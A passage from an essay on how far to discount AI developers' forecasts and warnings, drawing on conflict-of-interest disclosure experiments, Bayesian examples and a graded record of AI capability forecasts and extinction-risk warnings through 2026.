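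Receivers rated the paid and unpaid senders as equally truthful. In a survey, they also predicted nearly the same behavior from both groups. The mistake is understandable, because people who want to be believed usually have a good reason to tell the truth. They lose that reason when their audience judges truthfulness by what it already wants to believe.

An AI company that wants to seem credible to enthusiastic investors therefore has a reason to confirm their expectations, even if it gains nothing directly from the forecast. A commentator whose subscribers think AI is a bubble has the same reason to forecast slow progress. Readers probably find this interest harder to notice than an executive's shareholding. But the subjects in Thaler's experiment were strangers discussing partisan questions, while a company's investors will eventually see whether its forecasts come true.

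### Telling the audience about a conflict

Policymakers usually deal with conflicts of interest by requiring people to disclose them. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, describe disclosure as a constant across otherwise very different policies. Disclosure should help an audience that didn't know about the conflict, but Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that it can leave the audience worse off.

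Cain describes their experiment in detail in his doctoral dissertation. The 147 participants, all students, played either advisers or clients. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and knew that each jar held between $10 and $30. Clients read an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar from a few feet away for about ten seconds and then wrote down their own estimate. The researchers paid all clients for accuracy. They paid some advisers for their clients' accuracy and others for high client estimates. Half of the clients whose advisers wanted high estimates read a note in large bold type that explained how the adviser was paid.

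The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average across the six jars | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

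Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Cain suggests that advisers may have exaggerated more to make up for the discount they expected, and may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. Clients moved further from the suggestions after the warning, but the extra discount was too small to offset the extra exaggeration and was not statistically significant.

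Clients who received the disclosure had the most accurate average estimate, only two cents below the truth, because people tend to underestimate the value of coins in a jar and the advisers' exaggeration happened to cancel that bias. But these clients' individual estimates varied more, so the typical client was further from the truth than without disclosure. Because the cancellation makes the results harder to interpret, the researchers also compared the estimates with what impartial advisers thought the jars were worth. Clients who received the disclosure did worse by that measure too.

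The first column shows the opposite mistake. These clients knew that their advisers had seen the jars up close and were paid for accuracy. They still guessed $2.27 below the suggestions on average, which made their estimates less accurate because the suggestions were already too low. People may give too little weight to good advice simply because it comes from someone else. If so, some of the discount they apply to interested sources is not a response to those sources' interests.

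Even a clear warning may not stop a number from influencing people. Cain describes another experiment in which he and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States. Each student first saw a suggested answer that was either 50 percent too high or 50 percent too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to answer too high, others that it came from a person who wanted them to answer too low, and others that it came from a random process. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. Someone who reads "AGI within three years" and decides to ignore it may still give an earlier date than they otherwise would have.

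### When disclosure helps

Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that those experiments made dishonesty unusually easy to prove. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range containing the true value, and clients later received feedback that often revealed when an adviser had gone outside it. Church and Kuang let clients penalize advisers, and the penalty always fell on those who had given bad advice. In the original coin experiment, by contrast, an adviser who suggested $28 for a jar worth $20 could have been sincerely mistaken.

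Cain helped run the original experiments, so he has an interest in defending them. But his distinction is useful because AI developers make both kinds of claim. Outsiders can often check a company's statement that its current system passed a particular test. They can't show that an executive who predicts a capability "within three years" is lying, since she may believe it, and if the capability arrives late she can blame a shortage of chips. Disclosure and a threat to her reputation would probably restrain her more when she describes current systems than when she makes forecasts.

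Reputation may not be enough to solve the problem, even in the coin-jar task. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the task with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Cain and Banker also describe experiments in which disclosure made people trust advice less but feel more pressure to follow it. Clients who had just learned of an adviser's conflict worried that rejecting the advice would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decline without the adviser knowing. A minister meeting an AI executive in person may therefore find it harder to dismiss her forecast than someone reading it in a newspaper would.

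### Doctors and industry-funded trials

The best evidence that people discount too much comes from medicine, though it can be read another way. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues gave internal medicine specialists summaries of clinical trials of three invented drugs. They randomly varied each trial's rigor and what the summary disclosed about its funding. Of the 503 doctors they approached, 269 took part.

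The doctors could tell which trials were more rigorous, and they were more willing to prescribe a drug after a more rigorous trial. But when a drug company had paid for the trial, they thought it less rigorous, had less confidence in the results and were less willing to prescribe the drug. According to NEJM Clinician, the doctors most trusted trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that doctors marked down industry-funded studies by similar amounts whether their quality was high or low.

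The researchers thought this was a mistake. They wanted a trial's credibility to be judged mainly by its methods, not its funding (Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), an NEJM blog post, sided with the doctors.

Some discount for funding was reasonable. Industry-sponsored studies reach favourable conclusions more often than others, and a short summary of even a rigorous trial can't show whether the company ran other trials that it never published. The similar discount for good and bad studies is harder to defend, because rigorous methods limit what a sponsor can do to get the answer it wants.

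Suppose that half of all new drugs work, and that an honest trial gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. A favourable result from an honest trial then raises the probability that the drug works from 50 to 80 percent. Now suppose the sponsor of a sloppy trial can secure a favourable result 36 percent of the time, whether or not the drug works, and the trial is otherwise honest. A favourable result should then raise the probability to only 64 percent. If strict methods cut the sponsor's chance of doing this to 5 percent, the probability should rise to 77 percent. (These numbers are illustrative, and they leave out that rigorous trials are also more accurate.) The right discount for industry funding is therefore 16 percentage points in the sloppy trial and 3 in the strict one.

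So the doctors' discount was probably too large for the strong trials, too small for the weak ones, or both, though the experiment can't show which. The doctors also knew that the trials were imaginary and that the study concerned funding disclosures, so they may have reported more scepticism than they would show with a real patient.

People who distrust AI companies could make the same mistake. A test that a company designed, ran and reported itself deserves a large discount for the company's interest. But the company had little chance to influence the result if an outside group wrote the questions in secret, ran the test and published every result. A reader who discounts that result just as heavily loses good evidence.

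### False alarms

People often predict that repeated warnings about AI will lead audiences to stop listening, as the villagers stopped listening to the boy who cried wolf before a real wolf came. Whether audiences would be wrong to stop listening depends on what the warnings claimed.

A weather service that issues a warning whenever it estimates at least a 10 percent chance of a tornado will mostly issue false alarms, even if its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Residents who treat every false alarm as an error will trust it too little.

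Suppose a researcher warns each year that there is a 10 percent chance of a serious AI accident in the next twelve months. Her audience thinks there is a 90 percent probability that she is well calibrated, and a 10 percent probability that she is an alarmist and the true chance is 1 percent a year. Five years then pass without an accident. The probability of this is about 59 percent if she is well calibrated and about 95 percent if she is an alarmist, so the audience should lower its trust in her from 90 to about 85 percent. If she had said 80 percent each year, five years without an accident should reduce its trust to well under 1 percent.

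The executive's three failed promises cut her credibility from 0.9 to 0.07 in the original yes-or-no model. People who treat a 10 percent warning as a promise of disaster may cut the speaker's credibility by a similar amount after a few quiet years, although the evidence supports only a small cut. When a warning comes without a probability, as in "this could go badly wrong", the audience can't tell how much those quiet years should count against the speaker. Some people will conclude that she has failed repeatedly, and others that she has never been wrong.

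It is also harder to judge how far to trust AI warnings than weather warnings. Residents of a stormy county hear many tornado warnings and learn within hours whether each tornado came. With enough warnings, they could compare the hits with the false alarms and the storms that nobody predicted. A warning that AI may escape human control in the next decade gives people almost nothing to compare. Warnings about smaller and nearer dangers, such as a specific type of cyberattack within a year, are more like tornado warnings, and people could reasonably learn from them whom to believe. But different people may issue the two kinds of warning, and it would be a mistake to stop listening to one person because another raised false alarms.

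### What a disclosure leaves out

Suppose a newspaper reports the executive's forecast and adds that she owns shares in the company. Readers learn which way her forecast might be biased, but not by how much. The newspaper would print the same disclosure for an executive who forecasts honestly and for one who is promoting the company, so readers also need the record of past forecasts that Marcus wanted printed beside it.

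Disclosing that an AI company's chief executive owns shares in it may not give readers new information, because they already know that she sells the system. If they have allowed for that and then discount her forecast again when a newspaper mentions her shares, they will discount it too much. Disclosure is more useful for conflicts that readers couldn't have guessed, such as a professor who advises an AI start-up or an economist whose fund has bet against chip makers. Readers who learn of such a tie have a reason to change their discount, but they still need other evidence to decide how large it should be.

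The coin-jar experiment also shows that a discount based on advisers' behavior before disclosure may be too small afterward. A client could have corrected for the exaggeration by subtracting about $3 from each suggestion before disclosure, but would have needed to subtract about $7 after it. An audience that has estimated how much AI developers exaggerate should therefore check its estimate again after the rules change, even when the new rules are meant to make developers more honest.

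Audiences probably make different mistakes about AI depending on their experience. Small investors and casual readers resemble the individuals who took "buy" literally, so they are likely to discount developers' forecasts too little, particularly when a forecast includes a memorable date. Professional investors may do better because they see many forecasts and lose money when they misjudge them, although AGI timelines give them much less feedback than share prices do. People who already distrust AI companies are more likely to discount too much, because they may apply the same discount to a vague promise, a controlled test and an admission of failure.

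## How accurate have AI developers' forecasts been?

When AI developers have put dates on their forecasts, the dates have tended to be too early, sometimes by years, but several forecasts came true on time and at least one was probably too cautious. Few of the deadlines have passed. Even when one has, people often disagree about whether the forecast came true, because the speaker never said what would count as fulfilling it.

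Many of the forecasts in the table below come from a list by the researcher Jessica Taylor (jessicata on the forum LessWrong), who collects predictions about AI every year and grades those whose deadlines have passed. The table covers outcomes through late November 2026.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome | Difficulty in grading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk: a million robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | Missed | Very little |
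| Musk: AI "probably" smarter than any single human | 2024 | End of 2025 | Mostly missed | AI beats people at some tasks and fails at others |
| Dario Amodei: AI writing 90 percent of "the code" | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed, then apparently met at Anthropic by September 2026 | Whose code, and what counts as code? |
| Amodei: AI "may" be writing essentially all code | March 2025 | March 2026 | Not met, even at Anthropic | "May" allows either outcome |
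| Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic: AI working alone for eight hours | 2025 | Mid-2026 | Met early | How often must it succeed? |
| OpenAI: an automated research intern | 2025 | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements | OpenAI set the goal and judged the result |
| OpenAI: AI making "very small discoveries" | 2025 | End of 2026 | Met, and probably exceeded | How small is very small? |
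| Musk: superintelligence in 2025 or "next year for sure" | 2025 | End of 2026 | Open | Same as for his 2024 forecast |
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" | March 2025 | Early 2027 | Open | Four separate conditions |
| Sam Altman: AGI "probably" during this president's term | 2025 | January 2029 | Open | No agreed definition of AGI |

Six of the ten forecasts have reached their deadlines. Three were clear misses, two of them Musk's. Two were hits, and Amodei's counts as neither because it said only that something "may" happen. A seventh, OpenAI's forecast of very small discoveries, came true before its deadline. A different selection could contain mostly failures or mostly successes, so these ten well-known forecasts can't show how often developers are right, but they do show how particular forecasts went wrong and by how much.

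### Ninety percent of whose code?

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his forecast about code at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* quotes him as saying he thought AI would be writing 90 percent of the code "in three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. A photo caption in Fortune (2025) omitted the "may" and had him saying that AI would be writing all code by that time next year.

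He didn't specify whose code he meant. Fortune took him to mean all code everywhere, while Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, charitably judged him on Anthropic's code alone. The choice makes a large difference, as figures from several sources show. Fortune (2026) collected some from companies and a study in the journal *Science*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the share of lines merged into the company's code base, meaning lines accepted for shared use. Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d'Anthropic se défend de vouloir "céder le libre arbitre humain" à l'IA* (2026) quotes the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing.

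| Date of figure | Code counted | Share written by AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Microsoft's | About 30% | Fortune |
| October 2025 | Merged at Anthropic | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | Anthropic's, company-wide | 70–90% | Fortune |
| January 2026 | US Python functions on GitHub, a code-sharing site | About 29% | Fortune |
| May 2026 | Merged at Anthropic | Over 80% | Anthropic |
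| September 2026 | Contributions to Anthropic's code | Over 90% | Tahiti Infos |

Assessments of the forecast differed widely. Just over six months after it was made, The Information, a technology news site, asked Anthropic's own chatbot to grade it as a claim about all code, and the chatbot gave it an F. jessicata called it false in the relevant sense, because it is easy to write a script that produces huge numbers of worthless lines. A commenter replied that lines are a fairly natural measure of how much code there is. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the forecast after a year, expecting it to look laughable, but concluded that AI probably was writing at least 90 percent of each day's new lines. It had no measurement to support this, and the GitHub figure is evidence against it, though published studies always rely on somewhat old data.

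Amodei judged his own forecast generously. In September 2025 he said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. A little later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research believed that only a minority of teams had reached 90 percent.

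This exchange arguably hurts his credibility more than the missed date does. Nobody can be sure what programmers will be doing in six months, but a chief executive can find out how much of his own company's code AI writes, so a wrong answer is harder to explain as honest error. Still, he corrected himself as soon as Benioff pressed him, and Redwood Research thought the share might have been close to 90 percent counting scripts that people ran once and threw away. Anthropic has since said that its leaders' public estimates of 90 percent or more did include scripts and experimental code.

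Amodei's missed date is by itself weak evidence against him. Redwood Research read his "three to six months" as roughly a 65 percent chance of success within six months, and estimated that a sceptic who had expected the miss would have gained a little over one bit of credit from the outcome. One bit is a likelihood ratio of 2, so an audience that had trusted Amodei and the sceptic equally should now favour the sceptic by about two to one on questions of this kind.

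### How late was the code forecast?

One way to measure lateness is the slip, the time something took divided by the time the forecaster allowed. Amodei allowed six months at most. Fourteen months after he spoke, Anthropic's figure for merged code was still only "more than 80%", so the slip was already more than 14/6, or about 2.3. If the prospectus counts code the same way, the share had passed 90 percent by the eighteenth month, and the final slip was between 2.3 and 3.

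These numbers are less solid than they look. Anthropic calls its May figure conservative, because it can't trace everything Claude wrote and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. The true share may therefore have reached 90 percent sooner. On the other hand, if "three to six months" meant about four and a half, the slip was between 3.1 and 4. If Amodei meant everybody's code, the forecast is probably still unmet, and nobody can say yet how large the slip will be. (Redwood Research's own guess was 9 to 15 months, which turned out either about right or slightly too early.)

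Multiplying every AI forecast, or even every Amodei forecast, by 2.3 would be a mistake. In March 2025, Anthropic expected powerful AI by early 2027, about 24 months later. Multiplying that wait by 2.3 to 3 moves the date to between late 2029 and early 2031. But the code forecast was also 8 to 12 months late, and adding that delay instead moves the date only to late 2027 or early 2028. As with the executive's late forecasts, we can't tell from the record which correction is right, and the two results differ by at least two years.

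How far a forecast slips also depends on what has to happen before it comes true. Marcus recalls that Musk promised a million robotaxis in 2019 for 2020, and later promised them for 2026, which Marcus expected to fail too. Even if the cars do appear by the end of 2026, they will have taken about seven and a half years instead of about a year and a half, or about five times as long as forecast. A million robotaxis require a million vehicles and the permission of many regulators, whereas Anthropic can accept more code from its own model without anyone's permission.

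In 2024 and 2025, Musk predicted AI smarter than people in less than two years, but by 2026 he was predicting it within five. He worded the forecast differently each time, so a later date would mean little by itself, but he seems to have moved his date by more than the time that had passed.

### Forecasts that came true, and one that was too cautious

Schrittwieser's forecast shows that a general discount can make an audience less accurate. He expected AI to work on its own for full eight-hour days by the middle of 2026. According to Anthropic, a Claude model was managing 12-hour tasks by about March. Anyone who had multiplied his timeline by 2.3 would have expected eight-hour days in 2027 or later.

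The 12-hour figure comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. It is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the AI finishes about half the time. The forecast is one of the better-documented successes because METR's measure existed before the deadline and METR did not make the forecast. However, an employer who wanted a full day's work done reliably might say that the forecast had not come true.

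OpenAI's goal of building an AI research intern by September 2026 is harder to judge. The company announced that month that it had succeeded by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had still needed human intervention. The success is some evidence about OpenAI's planning, but much weaker evidence than if someone outside the company had fixed the test in advance. A goal also differs from a forecast because the company can work towards it, or decide near the deadline what counts as meeting it.

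OpenAI's forecast about discoveries, by contrast, seems to have been too cautious. In 2025 the company expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and a human collaborator, Levent Alpoge, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. By then Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the proof stands, AI made a very significant discovery about two years earlier than OpenAI expected.

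This also changes how an earlier missed forecast looks. Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem during 2025. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems. jessicata correctly graded the prediction as false, since he was wrong about the year and the company. But a listener who added a year to his date would have been closer to the truth than one who ignored him altogether.

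Mathematics may be unusually well suited to AI, because a computer can check a proof and an AI can try again as often as necessary. Progress there is therefore only weak evidence that developers are too cautious about medicine or robotics, but it does count against the idea that they always exaggerate.

### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic published three different forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive. On a web page summarising its recommendations to the White House, it wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027." In the formal submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". This second version is much weaker, since it gives only the earliest plausible date and extends the period to the whole of 2027. The submission also includes a more confident forecast near the start, that powerful AI "will be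 built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. A critic could judge Anthropic by the first version while the company defended the second, and both would be quoting accurately.

All three use a definition with four parts, which is more than most forecasts of this kind offer. Powerful AI should:

- match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually across most disciplines
- use all the interfaces available to a person doing digital work
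- reason on its own through tasks lasting hours, days or even weeks
- control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections

By late November 2026, some of this had arguably happened. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would exceed what almost any mathematician has done, but mathematics is one discipline and the definition requires most of them. In its 2026 account of its own research, Anthropic reported that AI was handling tasks lasting many hours and expected that in 2027 it might handle tasks that take a person weeks. It also said that Claude still fell well short of people in choosing which goals to pursue.

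Amodei's later statements suggest that he didn't think the forecast had come true by then. Semafor summarised his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), as arguing that powerful AI could be two years away. He may have moved his date to early 2028, but "could be" leaves unclear when he most expected it. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to catch up* (2026) quotes him as saying in September that a slowdown might give "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability". He evidently still placed those levels in the future, although they may not be the same thing as powerful AI.

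Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* reports a more specific forecast from Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, who personally expected AI as good as the best human expert in almost every field by about the end of 2027. Lin's forecast uses a more demanding standard than Anthropic's, so the two dates don't contradict each other.

The forecast is therefore still open, and people will probably argue about it in 2027 even if they agree on what the systems can do. A commenter on jessicata's list has already proposed a lenient reading, in which AI need only do what a Nobel laureate could do in hours or days, so it wouldn't have to make prize-winning discoveries, which take years. Redwood Research worried that Anthropic would admit a miss only late, if at all. If powerful AI clearly hasn't arrived by the spring, Anthropic's credibility should depend more on what it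 says about its forecast than on the miss itself.

### Forecasters with less at stake

To find out how much a developer's interest distorts its forecasts, we need to compare them with forecasts by people who don't share that interest. jessicata graded eleven predictions about 2025. Eight overestimated AI progress, one underestimated it, one was partly correct, and one was right. Only two of the eight overestimates came from the heads of large AI companies. Others came from pseudonymous commentators, one of whom predicted a score of 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test, but the best system reached about 37 percent.

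Optimism is evidently common among people who publish bold short-range predictions, whether or not they sell AI, though jessicata warned that such people are not a representative sample. An audience that measured Amodei's bias from his famous forecasts and attributed all of it to his financial interest would be blaming that interest for an error many bloggers also made.

The one correct prediction was Marcus's. He said that by the end of 2025 no single AI system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. This is evidence in his favour, and the prediction was specific enough to be proved wrong. But over a single year, a prediction that nothing dramatic will happen is more likely to be right than a prediction that something will. Someone who predicts every December that AGI won't arrive in the coming year will be wrong only in the year it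 arrives. To compare a sceptic with an enthusiast, we need questions on which either could plausibly be wrong.

Neutral forecasters have also erred by predicting too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. Taylor's one prediction in her graded list was also too low. She had doubted that AI would learn to solve certain word puzzles that are easy for people, but by January 2026 a commenter had found that two leading models solved her example on the first attempt.

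METR projected in 2025 that AI would carry out month-long projects by the end of the decade if the trend of the previous six years continued. Under that trend, the length of task AI could complete doubled about every seven months, but Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at about four months. A month of full-time work is roughly 167 hours, a little under four doublings from the 12 hours reached in early 2026. AI would reach that length in mid-2028 if each doubling took seven months, or in mid-2027 if each took four. Neither date has arrived, and the trend could slow again, so it is too early to say whether the neutral projection was too cautious.

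*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, is probably the most thoroughly graded long-range forecast. It described a very rapid route to superintelligence, which many readers thought absurd. Kokotajlo and his co-authors later judged that events were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, then revised this to nearer 75 percent. Something the scenario placed two years ahead would take a little over three years at 65 percent and about two years and eight months at 75 percent. These are slips of 1.5 and 1.3, smaller than Amodei's on code.

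The comparison makes the forecasters look somewhat more accurate than they were, because they graded their own work and an average over many developments can conceal a large delay in the most important one. They had given 2028 as a rough median date for an AI that could do any coding task better, faster and more cheaply than a company's best engineers. Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, later gave May 2031 for a similar milestone. Progress at 65 percent of the expected pace would only move 2028 to about 2030, so Lifland must also have changed his mind about how much work remained. A score based on progress so far wouldn't show that change.

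Company insiders still tend to give earlier dates than outsiders. Among the 2025 forecasts that jessicata collected, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gave a 50 percent chance of AGI within three years, and his colleague Demis Hassabis said three to five years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave a median of 2031 for a typical definition of AGI. The gap is a few years, much less than the two decades that AI Impacts found between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in an older set of predictions. But these are a handful of people using different definitions, and some outsiders expected AGI as early as any insider did.

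These comparisons measure only how much forecasters disagree, because none of the predicted AGI dates has arrived. Todd's scoring of forecasts for the recent past is the closest thing to a direct test of accuracy. In it, company leaders were slightly too early and most outsiders were too late. In that period, an audience that replaced the leaders' dates with the outsiders' would have gone from a bias toward early dates to a bias toward late ones.

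### What AI can do and what it changes

Economic effects don't settle whether a forecast about AI's abilities was right, though people often judge forecasts by them. Marcus cites a famous forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who then worked for Google. About ten years ago, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. Marcus replies that the number of radiologists keeps growing. This shows that Hinton's advice about training was bad, but only a direct comparison could show whether AI read scans better than radiologists after five years.

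Amodei's code forecast caused the same confusion. In 2025 Fortune treated it as a prediction that thousands of software jobs could disappear, and Amodei complained that people thought it had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90 percent of its engineers. He had said at the outset that programmers would still specify what the software should do. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90 percent of a company's code, its engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to write code that has very little value.

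Later evidence suggests a larger gain, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. The company says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and admits that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it asked 130 research staff to compare their output using its best model with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thought the truth was somewhat lower. Employees of an AI company have reason to think well of its product, but even a twofold gain in a few years would have a very large economic effect for one profession.

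Employment has changed far less than the boldest forecasts implied. One commentator on jessicata's list expected an AI agent called Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement, which was plainly wrong. UNIAN's Ukrainian news report *Доведеться жити на виплати* describes research by Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, who found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, though firms had become slower to hire young people. In computing and mathematics, language models could in theory help with 94 percent of tasks, but people were using them for only 33 percent.

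A gap of that size can make a capability forecast look worse than it was. If somebody had predicted in 2022 that AI would be able to help with nearly all computing tasks, people who looked only at everyday use would think the forecast had failed. How long people take to adopt a technology is a separate question, and a developer may know much less about it than about the technology. Even Lin, who expects broadly superhuman AI by the end of 2027, says mass unemployment would take longer, because companies would first have to build billions of robots to replace physical labour.

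Sales forecasts have a different record. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reports that Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. He quotes a sceptic who had bet that the company's annualised revenue would not grow tenfold during 2026. The sceptic came to think he had lost, but after growth slowed in the third quarter, he put his chance of winning at about 30 percent. Marcus says there isn't "a chance in hell" that Anthropic will meet its projections for later years, a forecast that is still open but will be easy to grade.

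A developer may predict job losses too early and still underestimate its own sales. Revenue grows when customers pay for AI, which they can do long before they reorganise their work or need fewer employees.

### Applying the record to a new forecast

As an illustration, suppose Amodei now said that AI would do some new part of Anthropic's programming within six months. His earlier forecast about code slipped by a factor of about 2.6, the middle of the range from 2.3 to 3, which would turn six months into about sixteen. The average slip in the *AI 2027* grading was a factor of about 1.4, which would give about eight months. His own record is more relevant but consists of one forecast, so an audience might weight the two factors equally by taking the square root of their product. The result is about 1.9, which makes the best guess a little under a year. That guess could easily be wrong by several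 months either way.

The same audience shouldn't apply 1.9 to his forecasts about jobs, which depend more on adoption, or to Musk's dates for self-driving cars. Musk's promised date for robotaxis has slipped so far that any new date he gives should count for little. For mathematics and the length of task AI can complete, developers' recent forecasts give no reason to expect a delay beyond the stated date, and adding one could make the audience's estimate less accurate.

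No one has a record of resolved forecasts about AGI itself. When an executive names a date a year or two away, delay is more likely than early arrival, given the missed dates for AI coding and self-driving cars and the general tendency of bold predictions to be too early. This evidence gives very little idea of how long the delay would be, so any precise number of years added to the date has to be taken from a different kind of forecast.

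## Should developers' warnings of danger be discounted like their promises?

AI developers' warnings of danger generally deserve a smaller discount than their promises, because it is less clear that a company gains when people believe its warnings. But a warning often implies something flattering, for example that the company's systems will soon be extremely powerful, and readers should discount that part as they would a promise. A warning may also be only a guess, even if nobody has a reason to fake it.

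### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and gave his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade as above 10 percent. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

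Four days later, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 American mortgage crisis, called the appeals self-serving and said humanity had nothing to fear.

Some outlets misreported the warnings. The Irish Times wrote that the whistleblower put the chance of extinction by 2030 at more than 10 percent, but the estimate was Hubinger's and covered the next ten years. Both men also said current systems pose no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Readers should check that a warning was reported accurately before deciding how far to discount it.

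### What the companies could gain

Dnews' *Οικονομικά συμφέροντα πίσω από τις εκκλήσεις για φρένο στην AI*, a Greek news report, lists Burry's four reasons for distrusting the call to slow down:

- Chatbots will not become AGI, so there is nothing to slow down.
- Competitors are catching up, and a slowdown favours the companies already in front.
- Companies that are about to sell shares need excitement, and they create it by claiming to be so powerful that they might be dangerous.
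- If a company cannot avoid slowing down, it looks better if it seems to have chosen to.

Only the first reason bears directly on whether the danger is real. It is also a forecast about AI. Burry thinks language models will not acquire a true ability to reason, and the mathematical results of 2026 count against that. The other three reasons concern motives and could be correct even if AGI is near, because a company can profit from a true warning.

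The columnist Parmy Olson had made a similar argument about advertising in April, in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. She called fear the industry's best sales pitch and cited studies, going back to the 1940s, in which people found an argument more persuasive if the person making it admitted its weaknesses. The effect was especially strong on educated or sceptical audiences. If she is right, chief executives can gain trust by admitting that their products are dangerous, and then use that trust to sell them.

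Regulation could also help established companies. The Tom's Guide article *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* reports that Alvaro Bedoya, a former Federal Trade Commission official, opposed letting large AI companies coordinate in ways that keep cheaper competitors out of the market. A safety rule that costs every company the same amount burdens a start-up much more than it burdens Anthropic. This gives a large company a reason to support such rules, though it could also support them because it thinks they are needed.

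Other critics are more concerned with what the warnings crowd out. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on exaggerated claims about a technology and helps to spread them. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) applies the word to companies that exaggerate their own dangers to promote their power, and argues that talk of extinction hides everyday harms such as copyright theft, bias and environmental damage. In Prospect, Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argues that rules built around "a future fantasy" would neglect existing technology. The linguist Emily Bender complains that news coverage treats people inside the industry as the experts and everyone else as sceptics.

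This is mainly an argument about attention, and it could be right even if every warning were accurate. Jones himself thinks there is a serious risk of rogue AI building biological weapons or attacking critical infrastructure. Concerns about the present and the future don't always compete, either. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September it used the same lawsuit to ask a judge to stop the company developing new models without outside oversight. But one lawsuit is weak evidence of how newspapers divide their space.

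### When it is unclear which way the interest points

The yes-or-no model can show how much these motives matter. Suppose an executive tells the public that her company's next system will be seriously dangerous. We use the same illustrative numbers as before: a prior of 20 percent, a 50 percent chance that she is an honest reporter, and evidence that is right 80 percent of the time. A promoter gives whichever answer helps the company. That answer was always yes for a promise, but it could be yes or no for a warning, because some promoters might expect the warning to attract investors while others expect it to attract regulators.

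| Share of promoters who would warn | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
| Half | 1.9 | 32% | 12% |
| One in ten | 3 | 43% | 14% |
| None | 4 | 50% | 14% |

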